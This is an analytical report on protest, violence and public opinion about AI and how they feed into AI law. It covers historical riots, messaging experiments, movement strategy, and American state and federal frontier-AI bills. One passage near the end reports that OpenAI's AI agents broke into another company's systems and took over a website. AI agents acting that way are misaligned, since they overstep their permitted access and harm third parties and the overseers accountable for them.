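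Policy did not move in the campaign's favour. When commercial firms withdrew from Huntingdon, the government arranged a Bank of England account for it and provided insurance. In 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect research organisations and their suppliers, and in 2009 a court jailed seven leaders of the campaign for between four and eleven years. Oxford's new laboratory, which hundreds of people had marched through the city to support, opened in 2008 after a long interruption. Official counts of animal procedures rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2013, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice.

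Militants may still have helped the moderates by making ministers keener to settle the issue in 1986. But the militants were active before and after that reform, and the main new laws in the years when intimidation was worst targeted them.

### The 5G mast fires

In the cases so far, people were reacting to something real, whether a wage cut, a reactor or an animal in a laboratory. The people who burned British phone masts in 2020 wanted the new 5G network gone because they believed a false theory that linked it with COVID-19.

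No concession could have resolved this grievance, because the masts were not causing the harm people feared. The British telecoms regulator, Ofcom, had measured radiation near 5G masts in ten cities and found that it reached at most about 1.5% of the international safety limit. It published the results in February 2020, weeks before the main wave of fires, but this did not prevent them. During the fires, Ofcom disciplined broadcasters that had aired the theory without challenge, and YouTube removed videos promoting it. Police made arrests, and phone companies continued building the network. In July the government ordered the companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, but for national security reasons.

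The fires mostly hurt bystanders. One of the damaged masts served a temporary hospital for COVID patients in Birmingham.

### When radicals help moderates, and when they hurt them

Historical cases are few, and each has several possible explanations. Researchers have therefore looked for broader patterns in elections, surveys and experiments.

Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In presidential elections, counties near non-violent protests shifted 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats, who were then passing civil rights laws. Non-violent protests affected news coverage and public opinion most when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, newspapers and politicians focused less on rights and more on crime and disorder.

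Wasow used rainfall to estimate how riots affected voting. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but fewer occurred where it rained. By comparing wetter with drier places, Wasow estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide, and the method assumes that rain that April affected the November vote only through the riots.

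Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found nearly the opposite for the Los Angeles riot of 1992. They compared local votes on ballot measures before and after the riot and found that support for spending on public schools rose near it, among both white and black voters. Much of the change seems to have come from people who registered to vote because of the riot.

Radical campaigners can raise or lower support for moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates was higher when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical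 aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

In an earlier experiment, the same three researchers had shown that violence hurts the group that commits it. People who read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists saw the protesters as less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more. The two results are compatible because this experiment concerns the attackers' reputation and the later one concerns the moderates'. Those reputations are no longer separate when the public can't tell the groups apart, or when opponents persuade people that the groups are all the same.

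A study of a British climate campaign found a similar benefit for moderates outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The protest was disruptive but peaceful, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of firebombing.

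Chenoweth and Stephan studied 323 campaigns and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. However, movements facing the most brutal governments may be more likely to take up arms, so part of the gap may exist because violent campaigns faced harder struggles.

Riots seem to have helped reform in 1831 and harmed it in 1968, and the main reason seems to be that voters had different choices. In 1831 both parties agreed on repression, so voters chose between repression alone and repression with reform. In 1968 the Republican candidate, Richard Nixon, offered "law and order" as an alternative to further reform. The depth of fear also differed. Property owners in 1831 thought they might lose everything, and such a small electorate could make itself safer by extending the vote to people much like its own members. In Los Angeles, voters were deciding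 whether to spend money on schools in their own city, and many of them sympathised with the rioters' complaint about the police. These studies give little support to the idea that killing or threatening individuals brings reform, because nearly all of them are about crowds.

### Did the attacks of 2026 change anything?

There is no sign yet that the attacks changed public opinion on AI. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's polling, which barely changed between March, before the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, and September. A steady average could hide shifts in opposite directions, and too much else happened in those six months to isolate the effect of one attack. No poll appears to have tracked support for PauseAI or similar groups over the same period, so nobody knows whether the attack made them look more moderate or more dangerous.

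The attack shifted discussion for a while from what AI might do to what its critics had said, much as American politicians in the 1960s went from talking about rights to talking about disorder.

The effect on policy is just as hard to find. Threats drove the treasurer of Saline Township from her post, but construction of the data centre went ahead. The hundreds of towns that have restricted data centres did so through ordinary local decisions, and sponsors in Congress were already working on a proposed national ban by the time of the April attacks. Intimidation may have influenced some officials without their admitting it, but the changes we can observe came through lawful channels.

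### What carries over to AI

In 1811, worse trouble followed agreements that only some employers kept, and new protests followed when parishes withdrew the wage rises of 1830. A company that promises a town jobs or lower electricity bills and doesn't deliver could expect a similar reaction.

The importance of alternative jobs probably carries over to AI too. On the LSE blog, Caprettini and Voth suggest that societies should consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing the adoption of new technology. Their data support the case for welfare and jobs better than the case against slowing adoption. Parishes without threshing machines were about half as likely to have a riot as those with them, so slower adoption might also have prevented some riots, though it would have reduced output, which the study did not take into account.

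Data centres, like nuclear plants, need a site, permits, electricity and years of construction, and a council, regulator or court can block them at every stage. But a company can release a language model to millions of people in a day without any town's approval. A farmer in 1830 could calm his labourers by putting his machine away, but nobody near a data centre can switch off a chatbot. Opponents of AI itself therefore have fewer opportunities to intervene than opponents of data centres, and depend more on national law.

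Some grievances about AI are also easier to settle than others. *Learning from the Luddites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Luddites probably knew they could not return to a time before machines and were trying to negotiate wages, job security and the quality of goods. An employer can compromise on such demands. But a compromise that delays AI in one county is of little use to someone who believes AI will kill everyone, and someone who believes a false story about a data centre, as the mast burners did about 5G, may not accept any evidence against it. Officials will have to work out which kinds of complaint they are facing, and they may well face all of them in one town.

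The biggest difference between these earlier protesters and critics of AI is that critics of AI can vote. The law excluded the Luddites and the Swing rioters from politics, and if the Swing riots helped reform, they did so by frightening the few people who weren't excluded. Critics of AI can also sue, organise and stand for office, and on many questions a majority already agrees with them. A handful of attacks won't make anyone fear a revolution, but they could make that majority easier to dismiss.

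## Which fears about AI lead people to sign, vote and organise?

Large majorities want governments to regulate AI, but very few people have written to a politician or joined a march to demand it. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, called this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund. Researchers have since tested which harms from AI make people more willing to act, and harms that affect people's own lives have done so more than the prospect of human extinction. None of these experiments measured how anyone voted, and only one of those about AI recorded any action people took.

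### How extinction compares with other harms

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 that measured how willing people were to act after reading about harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, 3,467 British adults took part. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

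The post doesn't explain how the index works. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers gave the most effective harm 100 and scaled the others to match. In that case the index would show how the effects compare but not how large they are. If reading about the environment raised willingness to act by seven points and reading about extinction raised it by one, the scores would be 100 and 14. Increases of 0.7 and 0.1 points would give the same scores.

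The petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often. Social Change Lab's proposal planned for eight groups. If the trial kept that design, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by around six percentage points to rule out chance.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four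 messages picked at random.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says they came last in every demographic group, but its results section ranks them fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks the six themes and 18 messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme could still move people to protest, and the top message could still be weak. With only three messages per theme, the results also depend heavily on wording. One line about an AI therapist was so unpopular that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked that theme as best and worst about equally often.

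The table shows both tests alongside figures for concern. Trippenbach and colleagues take the figures for loss of control from several polls and the rest from Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries.

| Harm | Social Change Lab index, Britain | Message test, United States | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested | No figure |
| Jobs | 58 | Highest average | 57% |
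| Relationships | 38 | High, for messages about children | 60% |
| Extinction or loss of control | 14 | Lowest average | About 60% |

Roughly equal shares of people are concerned about the last three harms, but the scores for action differ widely. The mismatch between concern and action is even clearer for environmental harm. AI's use of water and electricity ranks fairly low among Americans' fears but came first in the British trial. People may respond to it because it is visible and local. The score may also partly reflect the strength of Britain's large climate movement, whose supporters are used to signing environmental petitions.

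Both tests took place before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies issued new warnings and public discussion of extinction surged. The forum post compares the roughly 300 people at a PauseAI protest in London in February, the group's largest at the time, with the 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. It is also out of date, because PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, as Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

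### Near, personal and possible to fight

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction, the worst outcome, does so badly. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. They also find it easier to engage with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

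The argument about death is the weakest of these. It relies on terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce that theory's best-known effect. The argument about personal experience is better supported. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots, which a parent can easily imagine happening in their own family.

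The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, doesn't fit this explanation well, because it changed public opinion on a threat to whole countries. The researchers answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that people can respond to a threat of mass death once they can picture it. A serious AI accident might therefore change how well extinction warnings persuade people.

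The entrepreneur adds that a story needs a victim to rescue and a part for the listener to play if it is to move people, and that a story in which everyone dies has neither. He reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and that the other two predictors were harm happening now and concern for other people. Researchers can randomly assign what people read but not how angry it makes them, so people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

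A proposed data centre meets every condition in these explanations. The neighbours know who will hear the noise and when the council will vote, and if the vote goes their way, the company may have to build somewhere else.

Social Change Lab has separately tested whether showing people that they can win moves them to act, though on protest rights rather than AI. For *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (2026), Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues gave 3,493 UK adults either an unrelated text or one of five kinds of argument for protest rights. They wrote more than 30 versions of each kind so that the result would not depend on any single wording. One argument showed that protest works, using examples such as a local hospital department that campaigners had kept open. It raised by two percentage points the share of people who clicked through to a real petition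 or a tool for contacting their MP. None of the other four changed what people did. The message British campaigners use most, that the government is eroding a basic right, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text.

Two percentage points is a small effect, or 20,000 extra people for every million who see the message, and clicking on a petition is a modest first step. But the result matters for preventing violence as well as for campaigning. Surveys described earlier linked anger to approval of violence mainly among people who felt ignored. A campaign that makes people furious with AI companies and offers them nothing useful to do risks leaving them both angry and feeling ignored. Ostarek and colleagues suggest pairing anger at corporate power with evidence that ordinary people can win. That sounds sensible, although they have not tested it.

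### Why worry is a poor guide to action

In the same trial, the argument about corporate power did most to turn people against current restrictions on protest. The argument that protest works did most to make them act, even though it had the smallest effect on their attitudes. A campaigner who chose between the two by polling people's opinions would therefore have picked the one that led to less action.

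People can be very worried about AI and still not protest, partly because they don't expect to achieve anything. In Britain, 83% agree that everyone should be able to protest about issues they care about, but 73% think protest rarely or never makes a difference.

People may also not see their worry as political. In focus groups on AI and work, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This may help explain why jobs came first in the American test, where people only had to pick the most compelling message, but scored 58 in the British trial, where they answered questions about taking action.

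Asking people what would motivate them can give the wrong answer. Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to vary the wording and pictures of Facebook advertisements for local climate events. The advertisements reached more than 350,000 users in three British cities. What people said would motivate them was the opposite of what did, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026).

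Public support also depends on who delivers the message. For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the messaging firm Engagious tried out arguments for AI regulation on American focus groups. The first version cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A later version, which began with present harms and led up to future ones, worked across the political spectrum. Focus groups are small, but a much larger project points the same way. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies with about 55,000 Americans by researchers at Boston College and Princeton. They found that scientists and ordinary citizens were better than business and government leaders at persuading people to act on environmental, health and technology crises. The heads of AI companies may therefore be poor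 advocates for regulating AI, even if they are sincere.

All of these results are averages, which can hide a message's effect on the few people who become committed volunteers. A message that persuades only 500 people in a million to give up their evenings for a year may do more for a campaign than one that makes all million slightly more willing to sign something. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger were what moved people in the AI safety community, who work to prevent AI disasters. Warnings about extinction could therefore be the best way to recruit committed volunteers even if they rank last with the public.

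### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Neuroscience News reports that the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

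This is good evidence that worrying about one AI harm doesn't make readers worry less about another, at least in the short term, so extinction warnings need not weaken a campaign about jobs or children. But the experiments measured concern, so they can't show whether catastrophic headlines made people more or less likely to act on either kind of harm.

They also don't address a different version of the objection, which is about public debate and the policies that come out of it. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) note that warnings from the leaders of AI companies dominated the discussion in September. They also argue that much talk of AI risk treats it as a technical problem in the models, which engineers can fix with safeguards. Questions about rights, and about who compensates people harmed by AI systems, then get less attention. Newspapers have limited front-page space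 and legislatures have limited time, so attention can be scarce there even if individuals can worry about several things at once. Testing this would mean tracking news coverage and legislation.

### Should campaigners build a mass movement?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht says he thinks campaigners against human extinction would do more harm than good by joining forces with parents, workers and the neighbours of data centres, even if ordinary fears move more people than extinction does. He wrote the essay about two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025.

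Leicht's main worry is that useful demands keep changing as the technology does. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, would now be demanding a limit the industry passed long ago. Supporters often treat a change of demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move on from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

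He also doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI could draw large crowds to a protest. Organisers would have to attract people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those people might then take over the movement. Politicians would respond to the loudest demands with popular rules that do little about the most dangerous systems.

A movement could even weaken the support that already exists. A politician who receives 5,000 calls about AI cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the wider public mood the calls reflect. The calls are much weaker evidence of that mood if opponents can show that a few wealthy foundations organised them. Leicht would prefer small groups that each speak credibly for one set of people on one issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

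Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, makes the opposite case, for allying with people who have everyday worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that have organised will shape the result. Safety campaigners can't outspend the industry, so in his view they need allies who can supply votes. The article gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT. John Sherman, who heads a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, thinks campaigners should seek out people with worries like these.

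Sherman's career shows one of the dangers Leicht has in mind. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. An organisation that wants a mass audience needs people who speak bluntly, and some of them will make remarks like his.

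Later events haven't settled the dispute. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led a march through London. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, strained public services and environmental damage, but not extinction. Mills puts the turnout in the hundreds, below the figure for PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier. Two events prove little, but they don't suggest that a longer list of grievances automatically draws a bigger crowd.

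There are signs of a milder form of the takeover Leicht fears. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab regretted that protests about AI were scattered and local, and had not joined up as climate protests had. In *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab's researcher Cathy Rogers was more hopeful, and presented communities' campaigns against data centres as a promising new direction for climate action. Those campaigns exist because of AI, but the climate movement may be the one that gains from them.

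Staying small and expert also has drawbacks. Many AI safety organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that people with humanist values should lead instead. If many voters agree, the expert credibility that Leicht wants to protect will be less useful.

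A looser alliance, such as the Pro-Human AI Coalition, might avoid some of these problems. Its more than 50 member organisations keep their own names and causes. But one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. Opponents could easily use that link to call the whole coalition a front, so keeping the groups separate addresses only part of Leicht's objection.

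### Would pressure over jobs or water produce the right rules?

Leicht's objection about policy is strongest when a company can satisfy a complaint without changing its AI. If a county limits how much water a data centre may use, for example, the company can satisfy residents by installing a different cooling system and still release the same model on the same day. Similarly, a law that funds retraining for workers would not affect whether anyone can control a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

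Rules to protect children overlap more with rules for frontier safety. The forum post argues that both need testing, reports of serious incidents, transparency and independent oversight, though its writer concedes this is his least proven claim. A regulator with the power to demand a company's internal records could use that power for either purpose. But the tests differ, because checking whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself reveals little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

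His main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The law began with one kind of harm and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots, but it still deals with what people see and do online, not with whether a company can control its most powerful systems. California's legislature instead passed separate laws in 2025 on companion chatbots and on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Concern about children didn't prevent the frontier law, but people still had to write it and argue for it.

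The best evidence that people who worry about an AI catastrophe and people who don't could join one coalition is that they support some of the same policies. In the Engagious focus groups, participants supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centres. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for some rules on frontier AI without first persuading anyone that extinction is likely. However, it is easy to agree with a policy in a focus group, and these results don't show that people would march for one.

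Both sides of a coalition also have reason to resist pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state rules. A proposed ban on state AI laws failed in 2025 when 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht credits popular opposition, including on the populist right, and says PauseAI played a very small part. California passed its frontier AI law later that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption* again bases its case on children, jobs and electricity bills, although the state laws it defends include rules on catastrophic risk.

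That alliance would be harder to hold together if Congress offered to keep state laws on children and override only those on frontier models. Parents' groups could then accept a deal that gave them everything they had campaigned for, and the people most worried about extinction would have to oppose it without them.

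## How does public pressure become AI law?

In September 2026, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but by early December Congress had passed no such requirement. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why popular ideas can wait for years. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and a law becomes likely only in the short periods when they come together, and only if someone has a draft ready.

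| Step | What it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Many people want a rule | They want different rules, or agree only because agreeing costs nothing |
| Salience | Enough of them rank the issue above others | Politicians lose nothing by waiting |
| Focusing event | A sudden, visible event moves the issue up the political agenda | Attention fades before anyone acts |
| Proposal | Someone has a workable draft | Legislators are still arguing about the basics when attention fades |
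| Sponsor | A legislator can gather allies and get a vote | Party leaders refuse to schedule one |
| Law | A majority votes for it and the executive signs | A veto, or a bill so weakened that it changes little |
| Enforcement | A body with staff and powers applies it | A late start, no inspectors or trivial fines |

AI has been stuck at the second step for most of its short history as a political issue. McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of the problems Americans consider most important. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* reports that AI gained salience among American voters faster than any other issue in 2025. Both can be true, because an issue that starts near zero can rise quickly and still rank near the bottom.

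AI's low priority among voters matters less when people want to stop something. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a forum post, argues that public opinion is better at blocking policies than at producing new laws, because politicians can lose their seats for backing something unpopular but rarely lose them for failing to pass something popular.

### Whose preferences count?

The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

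Gilens and Page put the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model. The preferences of affluent people and interest groups had a clear independent effect on policy, but those of middle-income people had almost none. When a fifth of affluent people favoured a change, the government made it about 18% of the time, and when four-fifths did, about 45%. The government also tended to keep existing policies. Even when 80% of the whole public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

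The main reply is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. With so few disagreements, it is hard to determine statistically whose preferences mattered. But the near-even split doesn't show equal influence either, because the side that wanted no change started with an advantage.

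AI safety rules have 86% support, so affluent people as a group are unlikely to oppose them. The dispute over the rich may therefore matter less here than the other two findings, that organised interests strongly affect policy and that most popular changes don't happen. The data end in 2002 and cover only national policy, and state policy can be easier to change.

### A privacy law in one week

California's 2018 privacy law shows how campaigners can get past several of these obstacles at once. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million of his own money on a ballot initiative that would let people find out what data a company held about them and stop its sale. In March 2018, while his campaign was collecting signatures, the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. By May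 he had about 629,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

Technology companies disliked Mactaggart's initiative because it would have let individuals sue over any violation, and because the legislature could have amended it only with a 70% majority once voters had passed it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day for removing a measure from the ballot. On 21 June legislators put the text of the new law into an existing bill, AB 375. Both houses passed it unanimously on the 28th, and the governor signed it that day. Under one of its clauses, the act would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew his initiative.

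Unlike opinion polls, the threat of a ballot initiative gave legislators a deadline and made doing nothing worse for the industry than accepting a law. In return, Mactaggart accepted that the act would let people sue only over data breaches and would leave other violations to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could not start enforcing it until July 2020 and complained that he lacked the staff. Mactaggart then went back to the voters, and in November 2020, 56% of them approved a second initiative, which set up a dedicated privacy agency with at least $10 million a year.

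Most AI campaigners cannot use a citizens' initiative to make laws. About half the states, including New York, have no such process, and neither does the federal government.

### Frontier AI laws in the states

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on frontier AI, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Polls suggested that most Californians supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

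Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes how their recommendations shaped a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (100 million billion billion). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The law, which took effect in January 2026, does not require outside audits or let the state block a model.

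New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature had passed that June would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's, with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

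Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped this requirement after the veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should at least write and publish safety plans.

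All three laws address the fear of catastrophe, which was least effective at getting people to act in the experiments described earlier. No mass movement demanded them. Legislators such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York had drafts ready, experts supplied a compromise, and Anthropic broke with most of the industry to endorse SB 53. Public worry probably made it safer for governors to sign, but the same worry existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By the time he signed SB 53, the bill's content and support had changed more than public opinion had.

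Laws about everyday harms have had a mixed record. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on automated decisions in areas like jobs and loans, where the accountability gap is widest, but in 2025 it postponed the law's start date. In Connecticut, the tech trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a wide-ranging AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

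### Congress against the states

Companies complain that state AI laws would leave them with 50 sets of rules. In 2025 their allies in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and the House passed it by one vote as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Tran credits an unlikely coalition that included the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. Republican governors had also objected.

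Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the count suggests. A compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed hours earlier, and once the moratorium was certain to lose, even its chief supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the vote fits the idea of public opinion as a brake. Members of the coalition had to agree only on opposing the moratorium, not on how states should use the power they kept.

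Supporters of pre-emption tried again in December 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the same month. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

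In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have pre-empted state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. On 19 November, Trahan announced that she would change the pre-emption clause into a "floor", letting states keep or pass laws stricter than the federal one.

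Within 17 months, the leading proposals went from blocking state AI laws for ten years to leaving stricter state laws in force. Critics had a specific proposal to oppose at each stage, and sponsors who wanted the critics' support made concessions. But none of these proposals has become law, and Trump's order remains in effect.

### What one resignation changed

Dramatic incidents had already occurred by the time Congress paid close attention to AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 4 September, reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks. Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until 14 September.

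Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81*. Other current and former employees of both companies spoke out in the same week. What followed is the clearest test so far of what a focusing event can do for AI law:

- **10 September:** senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
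- **11 September:** the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported.
- **14 September:** details of the draft emerged. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".
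- **16 September:** a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory audits and a floor that left states free to do more.
- **29 September:** the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the November election, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that crises are now the most common occasion for Republicans and Democrats to work together, as they did on the 2022 gun safety law. Concern about AI led to several new bipartisan efforts in a week, but the momentum lasted less than three weeks. By then, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and the senators had no agreed text.

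The effects of Coxon's resignation and the incidents are hard to separate. The letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited both. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the FRONTIER Act was already before the House in July. The resignation probably added urgency to work already under way. The letter's signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so opposition to pre-emption united people who fear extinction with people with more everyday concerns.

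### The three federal bills

The three leading proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Oversight without binding federal safety standards |
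| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

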